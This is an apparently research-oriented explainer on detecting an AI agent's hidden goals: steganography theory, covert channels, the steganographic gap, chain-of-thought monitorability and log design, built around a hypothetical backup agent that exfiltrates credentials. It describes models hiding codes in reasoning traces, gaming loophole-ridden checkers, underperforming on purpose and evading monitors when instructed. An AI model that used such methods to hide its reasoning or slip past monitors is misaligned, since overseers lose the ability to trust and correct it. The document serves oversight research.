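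On this view, there is no further fact about which description of Armstrong and Mindermann's two thieves is true, because both predict the same acts everywhere, so one may as well use the more convenient one. Similarly, in automata theory, if two states of a deterministic automaton allow exactly the same future events, one can merge them without changing anything the automaton can do. The backup agent's a-states and b-states would then represent different goals only because different events can follow from them.

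OpenAI's question still makes sense if we treat a goal as a useful description of behaviour, because an overzealous agent and an evasive one would act differently in some situations. But this view doesn't make the question easier to answer. The description has to cover situations that nobody has observed, where the bounds on prediction are weakest. Looking inside an agent is attractive because it might reveal what the agent would do in a situation without anyone having to create it.

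The view allows for agents that have no single goal. The agent in the grid experiments nearly always reached the goal square when the key was useless, but its mistakes tended to be moves towards the key. A mixture of "reach the goal" and "collect keys" describes it better than either one alone, but an overseer who has to choose one goal from a list can't give that answer.

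## Hidden messages and steganography

So far, the backup agent's log has contained only short entries such as "compress" and "send". Real agents also write text, including status reports, messages to other agents and notes to themselves. An overseer who reads every word may still miss part of its meaning, because a sender and a receiver can agree beforehand that harmless-looking wording has a second meaning. Steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that nobody notices it. Encryption alone doesn't achieve this, because an overseer can see that the text is scrambled.

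*Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, dates the scientific study of steganography to 1983, when Simmons described the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange and will punish them at the first sign of a code. They need to pass information in letters that don't make the warden suspicious. With AI agents, the overseer is the warden, and the prisoners may be two agents or a single agent that writes notes and reads them later.

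In the prisoners' problem, the prisoner who receives the letter is meant to uncover its secret and shares a key or an understanding with the sender. Opacity theory has no such recipient and considers an observer who tries to uncover the secret. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* distinguishes two ways a system can leak a secret. An outsider may infer it from the system's behaviour, or a "mole" inside the system may signal it in an agreed code.

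### Noninterference and covert channels

Before Simmons, Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to run a program so that it can't pass on the information it handles. A program might leak information through a legitimate channel, such as the bill it sends to a customer, or through a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. The backup agent's status report is a legitimate channel that could carry a hidden message.

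Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated what it would mean for nothing to leak. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands make no difference to what the second group sees:

```
for every sequence of commands w and every user u in the second group,
what u sees after w  =  what u sees after w with the first group's commands deleted
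```

In the backup agent example, the theft is the secret command and the overseer is the second group. If the log omits destinations, deleting the theft leaves the log unchanged, so the theft doesn't interfere. If the log records destinations, deleting the theft changes "send outside" to "send", so the theft interferes.

*Opacity* (Ryan and Peacock, 2006) shows that noninterference implies a suitably defined form of opacity. Under noninterference, deleting the secret commands from a run produces an innocent run with the same log, and this innocent run serves as the cover run.

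The converse fails because any cover run is enough for opacity, not just the one that deletion produces. If authorised agents may use a second backup site outside the company's network, as in the earlier example, a theft that ends in "send outside" is opaque. The theft still interferes, because without it this agent would have sent its archive to the company's server. Ryan and Peacock also show that a weaker requirement, non-inference, is equivalent to a form of opacity. Non-inference requires only that some possible run without secret commands looks the same.

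Whether an overseer wants noninterference depends on the channel. The credentials should not affect anything an outsider can see, so that nobody can encode them in a message. But the overseer can infer the agent's goal from the log only if the goal affects what the log contains, so there the overseer should want interference.

The original definition assumes that the same commands always produce the same output. Ryan and Schneider's *Process Algebra and Non-interference* reports that the definition ran into difficulties with systems that can respond in more than one way, and that researchers proposed many refinements. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two reports on identical backups may differ by chance. Comparing such reports therefore requires measuring how often each one occurs.

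### Closeness to innocent messages

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two explanations of a message. Innocent messages have a probability distribution C, and messages with hidden content have a distribution S. The warden knows both distributions and everything else about the system except the key. A system is ε-secure if the relative entropy between the distributions is at most ε:

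```
D(C ‖ S)  =  sum over all messages m of  C(m) × log2( C(m) / S(m) )  ≤  ε
```

The sum is zero only when the distributions are identical. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure, because a warden who reads the message can guess no better than one who doesn't.

For other values of ε, the definition limits how well any test can perform. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss hidden messages with a probability of at least 2^(−ε). If ε is 0.1 bits, the warden misses at least 93% of them. But relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so 100 letters at 0.1 bits each total 10 bits, and the lower limit on the probability of a miss falls to about 0.1%.

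A warden who never makes a false accusation is in the same position as the observer in opacity theory, since both can accuse only on evidence that no innocent sender could produce. Even so, the two definitions can disagree. Here are two cases in which a status report takes one of two forms, A or B:

| Innocent reports | Reports with hidden content | D(C ‖ S) | Opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A half the time, B half the time | 1 bit | No, because B proves guilt |
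| A half the time, B half the time | Always A | Infinite | Yes, because either form could be innocent |

In the second case, Cachin's measure is infinite because a single B proves that the sender is innocent. The secret is opaque because an A never proves guilt. But it is very badly hidden, since an innocent sender would produce 20 reports in a row of form A only about once in a million times. Cachin's definition, like the entropy-based measures of opacity, accounts for this kind of evidence. Opacity and Cachin's definition agree when the distributions are identical, since every message with hidden content could then be innocent.

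Cachin warns that all of this depends on an accurate model of innocent messages. Well-encrypted text looks like random bits, so it is perfectly secure if innocent messages are random bits too, but no warden would let prisoners send those. Innocent messages may also vary with outside events, such as the news or the weather, so the warden has to compare each message with innocent ones written in the same circumstances. For example, an apology for a delay from the backup agent is odd only if the network is working.

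### Wardens with limited computing power

Cachin's warden can carry out any test, however long it takes. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn consider a warden with limited time. This warden can draw as many samples of innocent messages as time allows, and doesn't need a formula for their distribution. The warden then chooses some secrets and receives either messages that hide them or innocent messages of the same length. The warden's advantage is the difference between the probabilities that the warden answers "hidden" in the two cases. A system is secure if no warden within set limits on time and on the number and length of the secrets has an advantage greater than ε.

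Two distributions may be far apart by Cachin's measure and still pass this test, because no feasible computation can tell them apart. Hopper and colleagues prove that systems secure in this sense exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An overseer therefore can't assume they could detect every difference that exists in principle. Nor can they assume they could infer everything the observer in opacity theory can, since that observer has unlimited time to work out the state estimate.

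The proof depends on perfect sampling, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of their constructions. If the innocent sender is a person, for example, nobody can return to an earlier point in the conversation and ask for an independent second version of the same letter.

### No trusted sample of innocent reasoning

Language models often write out a reasoning trace before they answer or act. To apply the classical definitions of steganography to these traces, an overseer would need a collection of traces without hidden content. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular, because the overseer would already have to know which traces contain hidden content to assemble the collection.

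Borrowing a collection of normal reasoning traces from another model doesn't solve the problem, because normal reasoning varies considerably between models and training methods. Asking a second language model whether a trace looks suspicious isn't reliable either, because hidden content can look entirely normal and strange wording may be a harmless by-product of training. Anwar and colleagues reproduce an oddly worded trace from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording hides something or is harmless.

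Even a perfect collection wouldn't reveal hidden messages that had exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues therefore look at what a text enables its reader to do. Prisoners exchange hidden messages to escape, and an agent would presumably have some purpose too. If so, a hidden message should help a reader who can decode it more than a reader who can't.

### Usable information and the steganographic gap

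An encrypted file contains the same information as the original in Shannon's sense, but it is useless to someone without the key. Anwar and colleagues build on an earlier theory of "usable information", which measures how much a message helps a particular kind of reader. They extend it to any task with a numerical score:

```
usable information  =  best average score with the message
                     − best average score without it
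```

"Best" means the best result that any method available to that reader could achieve. In theory, usable information is never negative, because a reader can always ignore a message. Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase when someone processes a message, for instance by translating it into a language the reader knows.

The test involves a sender, who writes the message, and two readers. The receiver may know how to decode it. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability who doesn't know the code. An auditor sets both readers a task with known answers and scores them with and without the message. Then:

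```
steganographic gap  =  receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information
normalised gap      =  steganographic gap / receiver's usable information
```

Suppose the backup agent sends its status reports to a second agent, and the auditor wants to know whether they reveal thefts. The auditor collects reports from test runs, half of which include a theft, and asks the second agent and a sentinel to identify the runs with thefts. Without the reports, both are right 50% of the time. With them, the second agent is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The reports raise the second agent's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, so the sentinel doesn't get three quarters of the help that the reports give the second agent.

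An auditor should look at both the gap and the normalised gap. If the reports had raised the receiver's accuracy only to 54% and the sentinel's to 51%, the normalised gap would still be 0.75, but the gap would be just 3 points.

Cachin's problem is a special case in which the task is to say whether a message contains hidden content, and half of the messages do. Anwar and colleagues assume that the receiver always knows the answer and that the sentinel can use any statistical test. The normalised gap is then one minus the total variation distance between the distributions of messages with and without hidden content. That distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of messages. In both rows of the table of A and B reports, the distance is 0.5, so the best sentinel is right 75% of the time and the normalised gap is 0.5. If the distributions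 are identical, the normalised gap is 1.

Anwar and colleagues swap the two distributions in the relative entropy when they restate Cachin's definition. The swap doesn't affect this result, but it changes how the definition relates to opacity. In their order, the relative entropy is infinite whenever a hidden message could take a form that no innocent message takes, so any finite value implies opacity.

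### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues consider current models' steganographic abilities rudimentary, so they tested the measure mainly on codes they had planted. In most of these experiments, a single model was both sender and receiver, reading its own reasoning.

First, they enciphered a varying share of the words in reasoning traces and showed the results to a sentinel, while the receiver saw the plain text. The tasks were school mathematics, harder multiple-choice questions and tracking a series of coin flips. With an equally capable sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when every word was readable to 1 when none was. With a smaller model as sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were enciphered, because the smaller model did worse without the traces and so had more to gain from them.

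Next, they trained models to reason about coin flips in private codewords. One model learned two codewords, and another learned the same two plus two others.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

In the second and third rows, the sentinel lacks two of the receiver's codewords, yet the gaps are very different. An auditor therefore can't estimate the gap by counting unfamiliar terms. A sentinel that has part of a code may be able to infer the rest.

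In a third experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning. The model wrote programs with a back door triggered by a secret input, and the auditing task was to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of training for every sentinel. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, so the most advanced model available isn't always the best sentinel. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to partly decode each other's reasoning, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards limited their performance.

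The gap also depends on the task. In another test, the researchers edited some traces to include remarks showing that the model knew it was being evaluated, then enciphered words but left numbers readable. As they enciphered more words, the gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the original problem, but rose sharply when the task was to find the added remarks in the same traces.

When the sentinel had more time to reason, the gap shrank and it worked out the codewords more often. The researchers also trained a model to paraphrase the traces so that the sentinel could use them and the receiver's answers stayed the same. This nearly eliminated the gap. Hopper and colleagues mention a cruder precedent from the Second World War, when postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a code.

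Anthropic tests for hidden codes by training one copy of a base model on the original reasoning traces and another on paraphrased ones. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the originals may have contained a code. Anwar and colleagues argue that either result is ambiguous. Equal performance may mean that there was no code or that it survived the paraphrasing, and worse performance may mean that the paraphraser damaged the reasoning itself.

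To support this, the researchers planted six signals in summaries of loan applications. A light paraphraser did not fully remove five of them, while a more thorough one altered relevant content in 16% of the summaries. The steganographic gap for the six signals ranged from 27 to 52 points. The researchers had taught the model these signals directly, and they acknowledge that codes that arise during ordinary training may be easier to remove.

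One of the large gaps was partly an error. The sentinel was right only 48% of the time because the summaries were in a style unfamiliar to it. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35.

### What the gap can miss

A positive gap shows that a message contains something the receiver can use better than the sentinel can, but not that anyone hid it. The sentinel may be less capable, or the agent may have developed a shorthand that saves effort. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of steganography. An auditor who wants a fixed standard could use human readers as sentinels, and the gap would then measure how much useful information people can't get from the text.

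A zero gap doesn't show that a message is harmless either. In another loan experiment, the data were biased so that an applicant's nationality determined the decision, while the legitimate rule, whether income exceeded expenses, was right only 70% of the time. The researchers trained a model to write summaries that led to the biased decisions without mentioning nationality. With these summaries, the trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted 88% of decisions correctly. The sentinel gained about twice as much as the receiver, so the normalised gap was −1. Any capable reader could pick up the bias from the summaries, so the definition doesn't count them as steganographic. An overseer who checked only for a positive gap would have missed the discrimination.

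The auditor also has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some message has a gap of zero on every task in the list and a positive gap on some task outside it. A list that covers theft, sabotage and awareness of testing could still miss a message about something else. They also prove that a message can be useless to the receiver during an audit and become useful later, when the receiver learns another fact. The audit therefore needs to reproduce the conditions of real use as closely as possible, which is difficult for an agent with access to the web.

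Even with the right task, the auditor measures how well the two readers do, which may fall short of the best they could do. Underestimating the sentinel produces false alarms, as with the unfamiliar summaries, while a real gap goes unnoticed if the receiver is underestimated. A receiver that recognised the audit might do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in an ordinary test, because the receiver would have to match the performance of a sentinel whose ability it may not know.

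The method works only if the auditor can replay the message to both readers, observe their responses safely and see an effect during the test. It suits an agent that reads its own reasoning, because the company can run the same model again. If the backup agent's accomplice is an unknown outsider, the auditor has no receiver to test.

### What an overseer can certify

| Definition | What the overseer needs | What the overseer can certify |
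|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | A model of how secrets could affect every output | That the secret makes no difference to what the receiver sees |
| Opacity | A model of every possible run | Whether any message would prove that there is a secret |
| Cachin's security | The distributions of innocent and altered messages | A limit on how well any test of the messages could work |
| Hopper and colleagues' secrecy | Samples of innocent messages and a limit on computing power | That no feasible test would work much better than guessing |
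| Steganographic gap | A receiver to test, a sentinel and a task with known answers | That a message helps the receiver more than the sentinel with that task |

Of these, only noninterference lets an overseer conclude that a secret isn't leaking. Opacity and the two definitions of secure steganography describe how well a secret is hidden, so an overseer who confirms that they hold learns that reading the messages won't show whether a secret is leaking. A positive gap can reveal a leak, but there may still be one when the gap is zero.

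Noninterference is hard to establish for a language model, because anything it has read may influence what it writes. An overseer can still limit how much information a message could carry. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove that restricting the message format can bound how much private information an agent's messages carry, but that knowing the messages match their expected distribution generally doesn't determine the amount.

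Security engineers have long accepted this kind of compromise. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe limiting a covert channel's capacity as an alternative that takes fewer resources than closing it. If the backup agent could report only by choosing one of four fixed phrases, each report would carry at most two bits, whatever code the agent used. That is enough to tell an accomplice that the credentials are ready, but sending a random 128-bit key would take at least 64 reports if the accomplice could see nothing else the agent did.

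## Reasoning traces as an additional observation

An overseer who limits the backup agent's reports to four fixed phrases also loses text that might have revealed the agent's goal. For example, a reasoning trace may state what the agent is about to do.

In the automaton model, reading the trace gives the overseer a finer observation map. Suppose the agent writes a short trace in every state, and the overseer sorts traces into classes, such as "mentions only the company's server" and "mentions an outside address". Let T(x) be the class of trace that the agent writes in state x. After each log entry, the overseer updates the state estimate as before and then discards every state that doesn't match the trace:

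```
new estimate = { x in the old estimate : T(x) = class of the observed trace }
```

After "read, compress", the estimate from the log alone is {a2, b3}. If the agent mentions only the company's server in a2 but mentions an outside address in b3, the trace reduces the estimate to {a2} or {b3}. An agent in b3 always sends the credentials out at the next step, so the trace gives the overseer one step of warning instead of none. If the traces in a1 and b1 also differed, the overseer would know the goal three steps before the transfer, when the agent hadn't yet taken anything.

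A longer trace doesn't by itself narrow the estimate. If the agent writes three pages about compression in both states and never mentions the destination, the estimate is still {a2, b3}.

### When the agent chooses what to write

Writing the trace as T(x) assumes that the agent's state determines it, like a sensor reading. But the agent chooses what to write, so a more cautious model gives each state a set of traces that the agent might write there. Suppose an agent in b3 may write either class of trace, while an agent in a2 mentions only the company's server. A trace about an outside address still proves that the agent has the hidden goal, but a trace about the company's server leaves the estimate at {a2, b3}, so the overseer cannot conclude that the agent is honest.

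If the log also omits destinations and later traces reveal nothing, the theft is neither opaque nor diagnosable, because only some thieves ever give themselves away.

The overseer might still learn something from an innocent trace. If 80% of thieves mention the outside address, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the probability of the hidden goal from 1% to 0.2%. This result depends on the 80% figure, which an agent can change if it can choose its words.

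### Three ways to test a monitor

Researchers measure how useful traces are by giving them to a monitor, usually another language model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) uses the same definition. A monitorability score therefore describes a particular combination of agent, monitor and property.

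Guan and co-authors use three kinds of evaluation. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) ran six of Guan and co-authors' tests in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, where the monitor receives the trace and the context but not the final answer. The last column below adds a question about the backup agent that each kind of test could address.

| Kind | What the monitor has to infer | Example of a test | Question about the backup agent |
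|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the agent | Science questions with a hint at the answer | Did an instruction planted in a file cause the transfer? |
| Process | Which steps the agent took | Physics problems with known solution paths | Did it take the credentials? |
| Outcome | A property of the output | Questions about a chart that the agent never received | Will it send the archive outside? |

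An outcome test can measure detection only if the agent sometimes misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model it studied never misbehaved in the only publicly available outcome test, so the test produced no examples to score.

Intervention tests have a different problem, because an agent might have done the same thing without the intervention. Suppose the backup agent sends its archive outside in 50 of 100 runs with a planted instruction and in 10 of 100 without it. The instruction must have caused at least 40 of the 50 transfers, but nobody can tell which 40. If the monitor detects the instruction's influence in 30 of the 50, the score that Guan and co-authors use is:

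```
R      =  (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5  =  0.8     smallest share caused by the instruction
score  =  0.6 / 0.8          =  0.75    (never more than 1)
```

This assumes that all 30 detections fall among the 40 transfers that the instruction caused. But 10 of them could fall among the other transfers, in which case the monitor would have detected only 20 of the 40. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score is only an upper bound on the share of caused actions that the monitor detects. The lower bound is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.8, or 0.5. More data may not narrow the gap between the bounds, but the gap closes if the agent never takes the action without the intervention.

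The choice of bound can change a study's conclusion. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model to write more informative traces, a composite score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points on one task, while the version based on the lower bound fell by 6.22.

### When a trace can help

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much a monitor could gain from a trace in principle. Their analysis has four variables:

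```
X   the prompt
Z   the reasoning trace, which depends on X
O   the output, which depends on X and Z
Y   the property to detect, which depends on X and O
```

The ideal monitor has the exact probability that the agent will produce each output after a given trace, and correctly identifies which outputs have the property. It averages over the possible outputs to get the probability of Y. A practical monitor has to estimate both the output probabilities and which outputs have the property.

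The "uplift" from a trace is the ideal monitor's accuracy with the prompt and trace minus its accuracy with the prompt alone. It satisfies:

```
0  ≤  uplift  ≤  √( 2 × I(Y; Z | X) )
```

I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, the information the trace provides about the property beyond what the prompt provides. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If a trace carries 0.02 nats about the destination, it can't raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The bound is loose for informative traces. A trace that fully identified which of two equally likely goals the agent had would carry 0.69 nats. The bound would allow an uplift of 118 points, but the true uplift would be 50.

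The trace can help only if it carries information about the output, but that isn't enough, because the information may concern something else:

```
I(O; Z | X)  =  I(Y; Z | X)  +  I(O; Z | Y, X)
```

If the backup agent's trace reveals only the compression format it will use, the first term on the right is zero and the second is positive, so an observer learns a lot about the archive but nothing about where it will go. Even a positive first term may not raise accuracy, because the best guess can stay the same, as it did after a single large archive.

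A practical monitor can lose accuracy in two ways. The "information gap" is its error in predicting the agent's output from the trace, and the "elicitation error" is its error in judging whether an output has the property. For example, failing to predict that the agent is about to email the archive to a partner contributes to the information gap, while predicting the email but wrongly judging that company rules allow it is an elicitation error. The loss of accuracy is at most the square root of twice the sum of the two errors. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models. The steganographic gap is more closely related to the information gap, since both concern what a reader can extract from the text.

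Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the analysis covers an agent's behavior but not its goals. A patient thief and an honest agent that produce the same backup have the same Y. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their framework applies to properties of the model itself, such as its awareness of its situation.

### Training agents to write informative traces

Anwar and colleagues also propose rewarding an agent for traces that carry information about its output. For each output, the reward is roughly:

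```
log P(output | prompt, its own trace)
  −  log( average of P(output | prompt, trace) over 16 traces for the same prompt )
```

The reward is high when an output is much more probable after its own trace than after the agent's other traces. Nobody has to label the outputs as good or bad, so developers could use this method for properties they haven't thought of.

The researchers tested it on small Qwen models in three settings that each contained a loophole. In the coding tasks, a program could pass two visible tests without solving the problem. In the maths tasks, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third setting, the agent translated mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean, and the checker accepted any translation that compiled, even if it was meaningless. A monitor read the traces and judged whether the agent was using the loophole. These are the results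 at the end of training:

| Setting | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Used the loophole | Truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| | Task and monitor's approval | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| | Both, plus information | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Maths | Task only | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| | Task and monitor's approval | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| | Both, plus information | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Lean | Task only | 16% | 85% | 14% |
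| | Task and monitor's approval | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| | Both, plus information | 51% | 26% | 23% |

In maths and Lean, the monitor became unreliable even though the reward did not involve the trace. Rewarding the agent for the monitor's approval made the monitor worse in all three settings. Adding the information reward made the agent use loopholes much less and produce more real solutions.

The table is good evidence that the agents cheated less, but the recovery in monitor accuracy is weak evidence that an overseer could catch the ones that still cheated. Once cheating was rare, a monitor that always answered "no cheating" would have been right about 99% of the time in maths, 88% in coding and 74% in Lean. The actual monitor did worse than that in maths and Lean, and only slightly better in coding.

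The method also measures information by what the agent can get from the trace, so it doesn't penalise a trace that only the agent understands. The method was considerably less effective in a fourth setting, where the researchers rewarded the agent for causing the monitor to make mistakes. With the original monitor instructions, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the larger model's traces.

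### Readability and coverage

To examine the traces more directly, Anwar and colleagues used two scores from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Readability, which that paper calls "legibility", measures whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the trace unaided. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output. A language model scores each trace from 0 to 4 on both.

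The readability and coverage scores are independent. If someone asks in English for the longest side of a right triangle and the model reasons correctly in German, the trace scores 0 for readability and 4 for coverage. If the model writes only that it must compute √25, the trace scores 4 for readability and 2 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues checked the scoring by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense lowered readability to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and removing reasoning steps lowered coverage. They then scored five models on hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and the AIME mathematics competition. They counted only traces that led to correct answers, so a confused trace on a failed problem wouldn't affect the result.

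| Model | Readability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These figures come from 2025 models that had no incentive to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues say the scores can't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor, and they advise against using the scores as a training target.

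In the loophole experiments, average readability stayed above 3.9 out of 4 under every reward, even for the Lean agent whose monitor was right only 1% of the time, so an overseer can't infer from clear prose that a monitor will work. Coverage was more informative than readability. Adding the information reward to the other two rewards raised coverage from 1.7 to 2.6 in coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean, but hardly changed it in maths.

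### Influences that necessary reasoning leaves out

A reasoning trace can justify an answer and still omit something that influenced it. Some researchers have argued that this happens mainly when a model doesn't need the trace. They argue that if the model could have answered at once, the trace may be a justification for an answer it had already reached, but if it needs to reason in writing to solve the problem, the trace should show what it is doing.

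Bürger and colleagues tested this with problems that models rarely solve without a trace. They treated the trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without one. In one problem, the model chose between ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and compared up to 2,000 answers with the fact and up to 2,000 without it. A second language model judged whether each trace used the fact in its reasoning.

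For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the trace was necessary, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either fact, so both scores were close to zero. The score is the same upper bound on disclosure that Guan and co-authors use, so these results are strong evidence that the traces disclosed almost none of these influences, while a score near one would be weaker evidence that they disclosed most of them.

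To check whether the model applied the fact only after finishing its written reasoning, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the fact and added it at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the fact's influence therefore seems to pass through the written reasoning, although the text doesn't mention it.

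They suggest that traces may become monitorable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the property in question. If so, an overseer would have a better chance of seeing a theft that takes a page of planning than a slight preference for one server over another. The experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't show whether this holds for larger models with dangerous goals.

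### Control over the trace

Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its trace, such as avoiding a certain word. Researchers measure it because a model with more control might be better at hiding its intentions. Van Deventer and colleagues compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models, using eight control tasks and the six monitorability tests. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show whether models that rank high on one measure also rank high on the other.

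| Monitorability test | Six tasks: adding text or changing style | Two tasks: leaving something out |
|---|---|---|
| Physics solution paths | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 and −0.37 |
| Science questions with hints | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 and −0.13 |

Models better at adding text or changing style tended to be more monitorable on these tests, while models better at leaving things out tended to be less monitorable. The other tests didn't show the same pattern. On one about moral judgements, every correlation between these skills and monitorability was positive.

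Van Deventer and colleagues call the correlations descriptive. With 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and they calculated 48 correlations. Several tests also gave most models nearly the same score, so small errors could change the rankings.

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability fell at most output lengths, even for monitors that saw the full context. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage,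 without being detected. OpenAI also found that the model violated safety restrictions less often overall, so the fall in monitorability doesn't show that its goals are worse.

### From a score to a guarantee

Monitorability and diagnosability both concern whether an observer can detect something hidden, but they support very different conclusions:

| | Monitorability | Diagnosability |
|---|---|---|
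| What it covers | Runs from chosen tests | Every run in a model of the system |
| Result | An average score | Yes or no, with a limit on the delay |
| Observer | A real monitor, which makes mistakes | An ideal one, which draws every valid conclusion |
| Main weakness | The tests may not resemble real use | The model may be incomplete |

A monitor's success in tests and the diagnosability of theft do not imply each other. A monitor may catch 99% of thefts in tests even if theft is undiagnosable, because a single rare route that leaves no evidence in the log or the traces is enough to make it undiagnosable. Theft may also be diagnosable from the traces in principle while a real monitor misses the evidence.

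More tests of the same kind give a better estimate of a monitor's average miss rate. If a monitor catches all of 300 randomly sampled thefts, the overseer can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of thefts drawn in the same way. But that bound may not hold for an agent that chooses its route, because its thefts aren't a random sample. OpenAI writes that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

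An overseer would need evidence about the traces the agent could write, including ones it has never written, to turn the score into a guarantee. For the backup agent, the overseer would have to show that an agent in b3 can't write a trace that also fits a2. One way would be to show that the agent can't carry out the theft without writing out the incriminating steps. The test of necessity by Bürger and colleagues shows that a model very rarely reaches an answer without any trace, but not that it can't reach the answer with a trace that leaves those steps out.

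The overseer would also need a limit on the monitor's errors for every trace the agent could write. The limit by Anwar and colleagues averages over the traces the agent usually writes, so a monitor could satisfy it and still fail on a rare trace that a thief would choose. Intervention tests have a similar gap because they estimate how often an input influenced the agent across many runs but can't identify which runs it influenced. Diagnosability requires detection in every one of those runs.

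A monitor that reads the trace after the transfer may score as well as one that reads it before, so the overseer would have to check the timing separately. Training can also change what an agent writes, as the loophole experiments show, so the overseer would have to repeat all these checks after each round of training.

Adversarial tests can't prove such a guarantee, but a single failure can refute it. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to, so no guarantee for that model and those monitors can cover every instruction it might receive. A guarantee could still hold for runs without instructions to evade the monitors, but the overseer would then have to rule out the model adopting that aim on its own.

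## Designing systems whose intent can be inferred

A company that can't guarantee that an agent's hidden goal will be discovered may be able to change the system until it can. It could record more of what the agent does, remove some of the agent's options, or rearrange its environment, none of which relies on the agent choosing a legible plan.

### Choosing what to record

The simplest change to the backup agent's log is to record the credential step. The state estimate after "read" is then {a1, b1}, because the agent can no longer reach b2 unseen. The next entry is "compress" if the agent is authorised and "take credentials" if it has the hidden goal. An overseer who sees "take credentials" knows that the agent is in b2, from which it always compresses the files and sends them outside. The overseer is therefore certain of the transfer two steps before it happens. In Yang and Yin's terms,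 the agent was 1-step pre-opaque with the old log but is pre-opaque only for three or more steps with the new one.

The longest log that fits both goals shrinks from two events ("read, compress") to one ("read"). The log "read, compress" now fits only a2, so the overseer can also clear an honest agent one entry sooner.

Choosing which events to record is known as sensor selection. Sensors cost time and energy, so designers often look for the smallest set of events that keeps every fault diagnosable. For the backup agent, one event is enough, and there are two candidates:

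| What the log records | First log that proves the theft | Steps left before the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the credential step | read, compress, send outside | 0 |
| Everything | read, take credentials | 2 |
| Only outside transfers | send outside | 0 |
| Only the credential step | take credentials | 2 |

Counting sensors gives a designer no reason to prefer the last row to the one above it, though only the last gives any warning. With either single-event log, an honest agent never produces an entry, so the overseer can never rule out that a theft is about to happen.

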